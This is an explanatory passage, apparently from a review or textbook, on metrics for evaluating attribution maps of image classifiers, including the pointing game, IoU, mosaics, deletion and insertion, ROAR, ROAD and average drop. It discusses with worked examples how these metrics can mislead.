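A uniform map gets a high $E$ whenever the object is large. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, therefore divide $E$ by the fraction of the image that the marked region covers. They call the result **lift**, which is 1 for a uniform map.

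**Intersection over union**, or IoU, first turns the map into a region $B$ by keeping only the pixels above some threshold, such as half the map's maximum. It then divides the area that $B$ and $R$ share by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap R|}{|B \cup R|}$$

The table shows how the small Grad-CAM map worked out earlier scores against three places where a person might have marked the cat. The map's rows, from top to bottom, are 2, 1.33, 0.67, 0; 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0; 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0; and 0.5, 0.33, 0.17, 0. These values add up to 10, the peak is in the top left corner, and five pixels reach at least half the maximum.

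| Marked region | Pointing game | Energy | Lift | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left block of 4 pixels | Hit | 0.58 | 2.33 | 0.80 |
| Left half, 8 pixels | Hit | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| Bottom three rows, 12 pixels | Miss | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

The energy is higher for the left half than for the block, and the other two numbers are lower. In the last row, 60% of the score lies on the cat, but a uniform map would have put a larger share there.

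With real maps, the choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested two versions of their own method, which passes a class signal back through the network along positive weights. The contrastive version subtracts, for example, the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". In the pointing game on VOC, using GoogleNet, the contrastive version scored 85.1% and the plain one 79.3%. They also drew boxes from the maps on ImageNet and counted a box as wrong if its IoU with the marked box was below 0.5. The contrastive version failed on 57.0% of the images and the plain one on 38.7%. The contrastive map usually covers only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to point at the object but not to draw a box around it.

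### A map that always points at the centre

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues included a control that always points at the centre of the image, whatever the photograph or network. It scored 69.5% on VOC and 27.7% on COCO, where the annotations were outlines instead of boxes. On VOC with CNN-S, one of their three networks, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1%, slightly below the control. The plain gradient scored 78.6%, only nine points above it.

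They also reported results on harder images, where the target covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other kind of object appears. The control's score on these images dropped to 42.6% on VOC and 19.4% on COCO. A pointing-game score means little without the control's score on the same images.

### When the model uses something else

All of these metrics use the marked object as ground truth for which pixels matter to the classifier. Using IoU requires assuming that the classifier uses the whole object and nothing outside it. The pointing game requires assuming only that the most important pixel lies on the object, but this can be false too.

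Zhang, Lin and colleagues show a map for "sink" that peaks on the faucet, and they count it as a typical failure. They attribute it to sinks and faucets often appearing together, which makes the network respond to the wrong object. If so, the map describes the network correctly but still counts as a miss in the pointing game. In the same paper, the map for "father" falls mostly on a child, and they take this as a sign of what the classifier has learned about fathers. That map would also count as a miss.

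The opposite error is at least as serious. Suppose one classifier recognises gazelles by their shape and another by the surrounding grass. Suppose also that one attribution method is faithful, while a second highlights the animal regardless of what the classifier relies on.

| | Faithful map | Map that always highlights the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the animal | Hit | Hit |
| Classifier uses the grass | Miss | Hit |

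The second method never loses, although its maps contain no information about which classifier produced the prediction.

### Eight datasets in one benchmark

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight annotated datasets to extend such comparisons beyond everyday objects. The tasks are to tell men from women and natural scenes from urban ones, to find lung nodules and pancreatic tumours in CT scans, to spot prohibited items in baggage X-rays, and to recognise pets, actions and objects. The datasets range from 361 to 17,654 images. For pets, actions and objects, the subject's outline is a proxy for what a person would mark. For scenes, it isn't obvious which pixels make a street urban.

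They tested six methods on two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. With ResNet-18, RISE had the highest average IoU on five of the eight datasets, but the ranking of methods often differed between metrics. On the baggage X-rays, Grad-CAM had the lowest IoU of the six (0.12) and the best pointing-game score (0.70). On the scenes, Integrated Gradients had the second-highest IoU (0.54) and the worst pointing-game score (0.28). According to the paper's discussion, Grad-CAM did better than the others on the two medical datasets, but in the paper's own results it had the lowest IoU on both, with either network.

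A newer part of the benchmark scores the attention maps of a vision transformer. On pets, these maps reached an IoU of 0.31, while the best method on ResNet-18 reached 0.19. The transformer is a different classifier and may use different parts of the picture, so its higher score doesn't show that attention is a better attribution method.

Pointing-game scores from different papers are not comparable. On the benchmark's VOC photographs, Grad-CAM's peak landed on the object only 22% of the time with ResNet-18, even though the same maps had an average IoU of 0.50. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also used VOC photographs, and their Grad-CAM maps scored 89%. They used boxes, which are easier to hit than outlines, and a different network and selection of images. Those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 67 points, so something else in the set-up probably affects the score more than the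 method does.

### Radiologists as a yardstick

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) measured how well people do at the same task. They trained classifiers to detect ten findings on chest X-rays, including an enlarged heart, lung lesions, and support devices such as tubes and wires. Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test images as the reference. Three others outlined them independently and also marked the most representative point of each. The researchers compared both the maps and the second group's outlines with the reference.

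They tried seven attribution methods, three of them on all three network designs. Each classifier was an ensemble of 30 networks. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 generally did best, so they compared that combination with the radiologists, using only cases in which the classifier had correctly detected the finding. On average, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' in the 2022 published version (26.6% in the preprint), and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate.

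The radiologists were an imperfect standard because doctors draw borders differently. Their highest average IoU for any finding was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than theirs. Hit rates are less affected by differences in borders, since two radiologists can agree on where a finding is without agreeing on its edge.

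An accurate classifier can still produce maps that match the marked objects poorly, as happened with support devices. The classifier separated X-rays with and without devices almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.357 and its IoU was 0.163. Grad-CAM generally did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. In an image about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell of its 14 by 14 grid is about 143 pixels wide, far wider than a wire. The classifier may also need only a short piece of a tube to recognise it, in which case a faithful map would leave most of the tube out.

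Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether the map or the classifier is at fault. A low score can come from a faithful map of a classifier that uses the wrong evidence, a bad map of a good classifier, or a bad map of a bad one. The second case worries them most, because a hospital might reject a good classifier because of a wrong map. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, a news item about the published study, describes it as quantifying the validity of the seven methods, but the study's design cannot support that claim. The study does show that these maps outline disease poorly, which is reason enough not to use them for that purpose.

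Later work on the same images has the same problem. *MedicalPatchNet* compares the maps of a new patch-based classifier with those of Grad-CAM and two related methods applied to an ordinary network, again by hit rate and IoU. Any difference in score could therefore come from the classifier, the method or both.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, also found that results depended on both the network and the mapping method, though they didn't use radiologists' outlines. They took three networks that classify chest X-rays and computed the IoU between each network's maps at an earlier and a later stage of training. With LayerCAM, which weights every cell by its own gradient, InceptionV3's maps changed less than DenseNet201's (IoU of 0.777 against 0.699). With Grad-CAM++, the order reversed (0.643 against 0.690). Someone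 using only one method could have wrongly attributed the difference to the networks alone.

### Mosaics

A stronger test changes the images so that the right region follows from how the researchers built them. In the **grid pointing game**, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele proposed in 2021, several photographs of different classes form the tiles of one large image. The classifier receives the whole mosaic, and the method produces a map for each class in turn. The score for the class in tile $T_k$ is the tile's share of all positive attribution:

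$$G_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k} \max(a_i, 0)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, 0)}$$

The energy-based pointing game can also be applied to a mosaic of images, with a tile in place of an object. The score is the share of the map's positive values that fall in the target class's tile. If a mosaic shows a dog, a car, a boat and a pizza, and the positive values in the map for "dog" add up to 6, 2, 1 and 1 in the four tiles, the score is 0.6. The **Focus score**, from Arias-Duart and colleagues, is similar, but two of its four tiles show the target class and both count as correct, so the score expected by chance is one half instead of one quarter.

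Mosaics remove much of the difficulty with context. If a classifier recognises sinks by their faucets, a faithful map still scores well, because the faucet is in the same tile as the sink. Mosaics also prevent maps that ignore the class, such as the centre control or an edge detector, from beating chance on average. Such a map is the same for "dog", "car", "boat" and "pizza", so its four scores add up to 1 and average exactly one quarter, wherever the highlights fall.

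The test still assumes that only the dog's tile raises the score for "dog". The network receives all four tiles, and a furry rug in another one might raise the score too. A faithful map would then highlight the rug and lose points for it. Using the softmax probability instead of the logit makes this problem worse. That probability also rises when evidence for the car disappears, so a faithful map of it can have positive scores in the car's tile.

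Mosaics also differ from the photographs most classifiers were trained on, and a network might rely on different features when given four small scenes at once. The test is also coarse, because a map that covers the dog's tile evenly gets a perfect score whichever part of the dog mattered. A separate dog detector with no connection to the classifier would get the same score, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a map is faithful.

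### Localisation and faithfulness side by side

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method gives each channel a grid of weights instead of Grad-CAM's single number, and combines a coarse layer with a finer one. They note that annotations record where a target is and not what the model uses, so they report other tests alongside localisation, though they do not use mosaics. Insertion and deletion track the class score as pixels are added or removed in order of their map values. A randomisation test measures how similar the maps remain after random weights replace those of the final classifier layer.

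The table shows some of their results on brain scans with tumours. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, while Eigen-CAM uses the main pattern in the activations, regardless of the class.

| Method | Pointing game | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Similarity after randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 43% | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| LayerCAM | 31% | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
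| HiResCAM | 25% | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 20% | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Eigen-CAM | 12% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

LayerCAM came second in the pointing game, but its maps barely changed when the classifier layer lost its learned weights. In this respect it is much like the method that highlights the animal regardless of what the classifier uses, which localisation scores alone would not have revealed.

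SVD-Fusion CAM's lead also calls for some caution. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues chose its settings to maximise localisation scores on a separate set of images. Using separate images guards against overfitting to the test images, but they still tuned the method to find tumours. Its deletion score was worse than most, which they attribute to the unnatural images that deletion creates in brain scans. But insertion also creates unnatural images, and the method came first on that test.

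Pointing game scores depend partly on a tumour's size and its position relative to the map's grid. A stretched map peaks at the centre of a grid cell, so it misses a small tumour that lies between centres, regardless of the weights. Pituitary tumours covered 0.9 of a cell on average in the deepest layer, and Grad-CAM hit only 1.3% of them.

Tumour size does not fully explain the differences in lift, however. Two other kinds of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, covered similar numbers of cells (2.5 and 3.0), but SVD-Fusion CAM's median lift was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly by swelling outside the marked tumour, in which case a faithful map would score badly. The annotations cannot confirm that the classifier uses the swelling. To test this, someone would have to alter the swelling in the scans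 and see whether the classifier's output changed.

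## Removing and revealing pixels

In a removal test, a researcher erases the pixels that an attribution map scores highest, runs the classifier again and measures how far the output falls. If the erased pixels mattered, the output should change. The test doesn't require anyone to outline an object, and a map that highlights the grass around a gazelle can do well if the classifier uses the grass.

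### Pixel flipping

*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) explains that early tests of this kind were called **pixel flipping** because they worked only on single pixels. On handwritten digits, whose pixels are almost all black or white, researchers changed a pixel by inverting it.

Colours have no such obvious opposite. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore replaced small squares of a photograph with random colours. They ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels by their scores in the map and replaced them one at a time, most relevant first. After each replacement they ran the classifier and recorded its score for the class it had originally predicted. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. Their measure, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in that score:

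$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. A higher value means the score fell sooner or further.

Samek and colleagues compared three methods with a random order, using 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which all five researchers had helped introduce in an earlier paper, did best on all three. The gradient did worse than the random order on one collection of scenes, but with the same classifier it at first did clearly better than random on another collection. The researchers suggest that the collection where it did worse differed from the classifier's training photographs, so the gradient described how the network behaves on inputs it had learned little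 about.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two curves along with RISE. **Deletion** starts with the photograph and sets pixels to zero in batches, in the order given by the map, until none are left. The score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, so a low score is good. **Insertion** starts with a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

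Suppose a photograph of a cat has four patches, showing the head, the body, a sofa and a wall. One map ranks them in that order and another in the reverse order. The table gives invented probabilities for "cat" as the patches disappear.

| Order of removal | None | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | All 4 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, sofa, wall | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
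| Wall, sofa, body, head | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.575 |

Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, and its height is the average of the probabilities at its two ends. The first score is therefore (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.30, and the second is (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.575.

The same numbers give the insertion scores if insertion starts from the blank image on which deletion ends. Restoring only the head produces the same image as the second map's first three removals, with a probability of 0.3. Restoring the body, sofa and wall then raises the probability to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The first map's insertion curve is the second map's deletion curve in reverse, and its insertion score is 0.575. The curves no longer have to match in this way if insertion starts from a blurred image.

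Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues point out in *Learn to Rank* (2026) that both scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. A map that gives the four patches 100, 3, 2 and 1 scores the same as one that gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, though the two heatmaps would look very different.

Petsiuk and colleagues reported these averages for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

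| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |

The table doesn't include a random map, so it doesn't show how well a map with no information would have done. RISE also has an advantage because it makes its maps by dimming parts of the photograph, much as the deletion test removes them.

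A method can do well on one curve and poorly on the other. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion begins near the real photograph and insertion begins far from it. In its experiments, sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion, and it attributes RISE's strong insertion scores to this. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) says that the first few steps largely determine either score. Researchers also stop at different points, so scores with the same name may not be comparable. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that change only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels.

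### Missing evidence or a damaged image?

The main objection to these tests is that a half-erased photograph is an out-of-distribution input. The classifier was not trained on such images, so its output may fall because the image is strange, even if the evidence for the class is still there. The output may also rise because of a shape the test itself creates. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the first pixels inserted into a plain canvas happen to form an oval, the classifier may detect a balloon.

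Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification had survived, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

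Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, looked for signs of this problem in five networks on each of three datasets. They expected the probability to fall or stay level at each deletion step, but it did so in only about 65% of them. Some of the rises may be legitimate, since removing a dog from a picture of a dog and a cat should raise the probability of "cat".

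In their experiments, a random map had an average deletion score of 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310. Scores varied too much between networks and datasets for this to show that the random map is better, but a useful test should have separated the two easily. On deletion, the random map came last of all the maps they tried in only 2 of the 15 combinations of network and dataset, compared with 11 for insertion into a black image and 12 for insertion into a blurred one.

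A likely reason is that removing pixels according to a random map scatters black specks over the whole photograph, while removing them according to Grad-CAM cuts out a few smooth areas. Specks can disrupt a network's output without hiding much of the image. Petsiuk and colleagues had avoided masking pixels independently in RISE because slight changes to pixel values can greatly change the output.

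The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. A black fill can't remove a black ball, just as Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can't highlight one. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant fill for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings. For insertion, they preferred to start from a blurred image, which avoids the sharp edges that cause the balloon problem.

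In Nieradzik and colleagues' results, changing the starting image from black to blurred raised the random map's insertion score from 0.302 to 0.528. The change also affected how Integrated Gradients compared with a variant that uses a blurred baseline. With a black starting image, the two scored almost the same, at 0.532 and 0.521. With a blurred one, the variant scored 0.758 and Integrated Gradients 0.712, perhaps because the test and the variant then shared a baseline.

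Most people who look at a map want to know what the classifier's prediction for the intact photograph is based on, and a large response to black squares is poor evidence of that. Expecting a faithful map to predict the classifier's response to a damaged image is reasonable if the question is how the network responds to black squares.

### ROAR: training again after each removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to remove the effect of unfamiliar images with **ROAR** (RemOve And Retrain). The test has four steps:

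1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A method scores better the faster the accuracy falls. Since the new networks were trained on images with blanked-out pixels, the blanks alone should no longer lower their accuracy.

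They first tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy dropped quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features.

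They then tested 18 versions of attribution methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. They trained five networks on each altered dataset, for a total of 2,700. The table shows some of the ImageNet accuracies, where a lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method. The edge detector and the random order don't use the classifier. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of several noisy gradient maps, and VarGrad takes their variance.

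| Order of removal | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7% | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 72.9% | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 72.9% | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.3% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4% | 41.6% | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 69.2% | 39.2% | 10.4% |

Hooker and colleagues concluded that the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than a random order, although in their own figures Guided Backpropagation was slightly ahead of random at 10%. The result came partly from ranking strongly negative pixels last, as if they mattered least. When the researchers squared the scores, so that only their size counted, all three methods did slightly better than random.

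Hooker and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest. Higher accuracy now indicates a better method, and the ranking changes completely. With 10% of the pixels left in the bird photographs, networks reached 62.6% accuracy with Integrated Gradients, 55.3% with SmoothGrad-Squared and 37.2% with a random choice of pixels. Hooker and colleagues considered this version easier and less able to separate methods. Still, a method hasn't clearly failed if it does worse than random when its top pixels are removed but far better than random when they are kept.

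ROAR also changes what is being tested, because the map describes the original network and ROAR scores it using a retrained one. The hospital classifier, for example, relies only on a printed cross. A faithful map highlights the cross, so ROAR removes it from every X-ray. The retrained network learns to use the cloudy patch in the lung instead, so its accuracy barely falls and the faithful map scores poorly. A map that highlights both the cross and the lung would score better, even though the original classifier ignores the lung.

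Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model, but argue that when accuracy does drop, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. The X-ray example shows how this inference can fail. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Under the three meanings of ground truth, retraining moves the test from the model towards the data.

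### How the shape of the gaps reveals the class

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found a second problem with retraining. If the classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right", a researcher using a good map will blank out the object. The new network can then tell the class from the position of the blank area, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good map scores badly.

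They describe this with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask would add if the altered image were already known. If every removed pixel has the same colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is close to zero and does not cancel the second.

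To see how much the masks revealed, they trained networks on the masks alone, without pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The best reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks trained on full images.

Such leakage may also explain part of the reversal in Hooker and colleagues' results. It raises accuracy whether researchers remove the important pixels or keep them. Higher accuracy counts against a method in the first case and in its favour in the second. Rong and colleagues saw the same pattern with a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. When they filled the removed pixels with a constant value, it was the worst of four related methods if they removed the most relevant pixels first, and the best if they removed the least relevant first.

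### ROAD: filling the gaps from their surroundings

Their solution, **ROAD** (RemOve And Debias), makes the gaps hard to see. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

When a missing pixel's neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels as exact averages of their neighbours. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that the method works only for images, because it relies on neighbouring pixels having similar values.

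Rong and colleagues tested the new fill on eight versions of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They measured how well rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
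| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD omits retraining because it no longer made much difference to the rankings. This cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. ROAD also tests the original classifier as a result, which removes the main conceptual objection to ROAR.

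The agreement between the two orders is encouraging, but both tests could still be wrong. Rong and colleagues point out that a good method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels and therefore do better on one test than the other, so perfect agreement may not be desirable.

### Blurred maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026) showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that both tests are biased towards blurry maps. They first compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. When they removed 90% of the pixels as scattered dots, retrained networks reached 62.0% accuracy, compared with 5.3% when they removed the same share as a single rectangle. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as far better, even though neither method used any information about a classifier.

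They then blurred the maps of various methods, without using the classifier or the photographs. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Blurring had no consistent effect for Grad-CAM, probably because its maps are already smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing its own method's maps brought their ROAR score level with Grad-CAM's.

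ROAD's fill may even encourage this bias. If a map's highest scores are scattered, most removed pixels still have their neighbours, so the weighted average nearly restores their original values. If the scores form a blob, the pixels in the middle have no surviving neighbours, so their detail is lost.

Song and colleagues also prove that a map can lose all information about the model and still improve its ROAR score. In their example, an image has two black-or-white pixels and the label is the colour of the first. Half of the maps rank the first pixel higher and half the second. After the top pixel is removed, the best possible retrained classifier is right 75% of the time. If every map is replaced with one that always ranks the first pixel higher, the maps no longer differ from model to model, but removing the top pixel now removes the label from every image. Accuracy falls to 50%, the best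 ROAR score available. The constant map succeeds because it happens to fit the data, much as the map that always points at the centre does in the pointing game.

Blurring a map can't add information about the model, but it can make existing information easier to use, just as averaging can bring a noisy measurement closer to the truth. Some of the blurred maps may have been better rankings, but the blurring experiments show that a higher ROAR or ROAD score is not enough to establish this. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth the maps are alongside the scores.

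### When several sets of pixels are enough

Even a perfect fill would not solve the problem of redundant evidence. Suppose the hospital's machine prints two crosses on the X-ray, and the classifier gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.9 if the image contains at least one cross and 0.1 otherwise. We can divide the X-ray into four patches: the left cross, the right cross, the lung and the background.

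| Order of patches in the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Left cross, right cross, lung, background | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Left cross, lung, background, right cross | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The second map has the best possible insertion score, because one cross is enough for the prediction. It also has the worst possible deletion score, because the probability doesn't fall until both crosses are gone. Swapping the crosses in either map would not change its scores. Each cross is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, and no fact about the classifier makes one more important than the other.

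Photographs are highly redundant. The networks that reached 63.53% accuracy on ImageNet were given only a random tenth of the pixels, so it must be possible to classify most images from many different small sets of pixels. This makes a flat accuracy curve hard to interpret. In the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10, ROAR accuracy for Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Either the maps had missed the important pixels, or the remaining pixels repeated the same evidence.

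Hooker and colleagues argue that testing several levels of removal should reveal redundancy, because accuracy should drop suddenly once the last copy of the information is removed. They accept that this isn't enough for a model that follows a rule such as "A or D" and ignores one of the two inputs. A random ranking could then beat the best possible ranking, unless the researcher recomputes the maps after each round of training.

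### Changing every pixel slightly

Nieradzik and colleagues avoid blank areas. They change every pixel value by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, up or down, using the gradient to choose the direction that should weaken the prediction most. The altered photograph looks the same as the original. They then undo the changes in the order given by the map and measure the area under the probability curve, so a high score means that the probability recovered quickly. The probability moved in the expected direction in 97% of steps. The random map came last in all 15 combinations of network and dataset, and an edge detector came second to last.

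SmoothGrad had the highest average score and the plain gradient came second, which is what one should expect from the way the test works. For a very small change of size $\varepsilon$, undoing the change to pixel value $x_i$ restores roughly

$$\varepsilon\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

of the lost probability. Ranking pixels by the size of their gradient is therefore close to the best strategy by construction. The test also inherits the gradient's blindness to saturation, since a tiny change has no effect where the output has gone flat. Passing the check with trivial maps shows that the test responds to something about the model, but this may be only its sensitivity to tiny changes.

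### Training a method on its own test

ROAR, deletion and insertion all remain in use, and some researchers now optimise the scores directly. Schinagl and colleagues trained a separate network, AHA, to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion scores for a vision transformer. Sorting pixels gives no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation. They averaged their evaluation over black, grey and blurred fills so that the result depends less on any one fill.

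AHA's average deletion score on ImageNet was 0.138, compared with 0.186 for Integrated Gradients and 0.286 for Grad-CAM. Three more training steps on each test image lowered AHA's deletion score to 0.122 and raised its insertion score from 0.611 to 0.649. These steps need no labels, so they are a legitimate part of the method, but they adjust the map to the same quantity that is then used as evidence of its quality.

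Schinagl and colleagues recognised that training on single pixels could teach AHA to exploit the classifier's weaknesses by finding scattered pixels that break the prediction when they turn black, whether or not the classifier relies on them in the intact photograph. To discourage this, they ranked larger squares during training, varied their size and position, and penalised isolated peaks. They also describe deletion and insertion as proxies whose results are sensitive to the fill used for hidden pixels.

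As further support, they report that AHA did well on ROAD and on a comparison with outlined objects. But ROAD is another removal test, and the comparison with outlines measures plausibility. The refined maps ranked first with one transformer and second with another on average drop, which checks the classifier's output once after multiplying the photograph by the map. These scores cannot establish whether AHA found the pixels the transformer uses or became good at passing removal tests. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a network whose relevant pixels are known in advance.

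## Confidence scores for class activation maps and how they were fooled

Deletion and insertion take many classifier runs per map and use only the rank order of the pixels. Researchers who work on class activation maps often prefer a shorter test that takes one extra run and uses the map's actual values. They rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, multiply the photograph by it, and measure how confident the classifier still is.

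### Average drop and average increase

*Grad-CAM++* introduced two scores of this kind along with the method of the same name. Let $Y_i$ be the classifier's confidence in the chosen class on photograph $i$, and $O_i$ its confidence when the photograph has been multiplied by the map. **Average drop** is the mean percentage of confidence lost, and **average increase** is the percentage of photographs on which confidence rises:

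$$\text{AD} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}, \qquad \text{AI} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[O_i > Y_i]$$

A low drop and a high increase count as good. Hiding parts of a photograph normally lowers the classifier's confidence, so a map that keeps confidence high is presumed to show what the classifier needs, whether the object or its surroundings. Confidence may even rise if the map hides something distracting.

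Four invented photographs show how the scores work.

| Photograph | Confidence, full | Confidence, masked | Drop | Counts as an increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% | No |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 10% | No |
| C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0% | Yes |
| D | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0% | Yes |

The average drop is 15% and the average increase is 50%. Photographs C and D count equally towards the increase, although confidence rose by 0.30 in one and 0.01 in the other.

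Grad-CAM++ had a lower average drop than Grad-CAM both on ImageNet with VGG-16 (36.84% against 46.56%) and on VOC (19.53% against 28.54%). On VOC, however, Grad-CAM had the better average increase (21.43% against 18.96%).

Average drop can change even if the ranking of the pixels stays the same. When the 4 by 4 Grad-CAM map worked out earlier is divided by its maximum of 2, its values average 0.31, so an evenly bright photograph would keep about 31% of its brightness after masking. Taking the square root of every value raises the average to 0.46 without changing the ranking. The classifier then gets a brighter picture and will probably lose less confidence. *Grad-CAM++* notes that Grad-CAM's maps generally have lower values on the object, so some of Grad-CAM++'s advantage in the original comparison may come from letting more of the photograph through.

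### Fake-CAM

A map that is 1 everywhere gets the best possible average drop, since multiplying a photograph by 1 changes nothing, and the metric has no penalty to exclude such a map. People who trained networks to produce maps already knew about this solution. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) adds a penalty to its training objective to exclude it.

Poppi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with **Fake-CAM**, a map that is 1 everywhere except for the top left pixel, which is 0. It contains no information about the classifier, the class or the photograph. (They describe it as a CAM in which every channel has a weight of $1/N$. That would produce the average of the activation maps, but their scores fit only a map of ones.)

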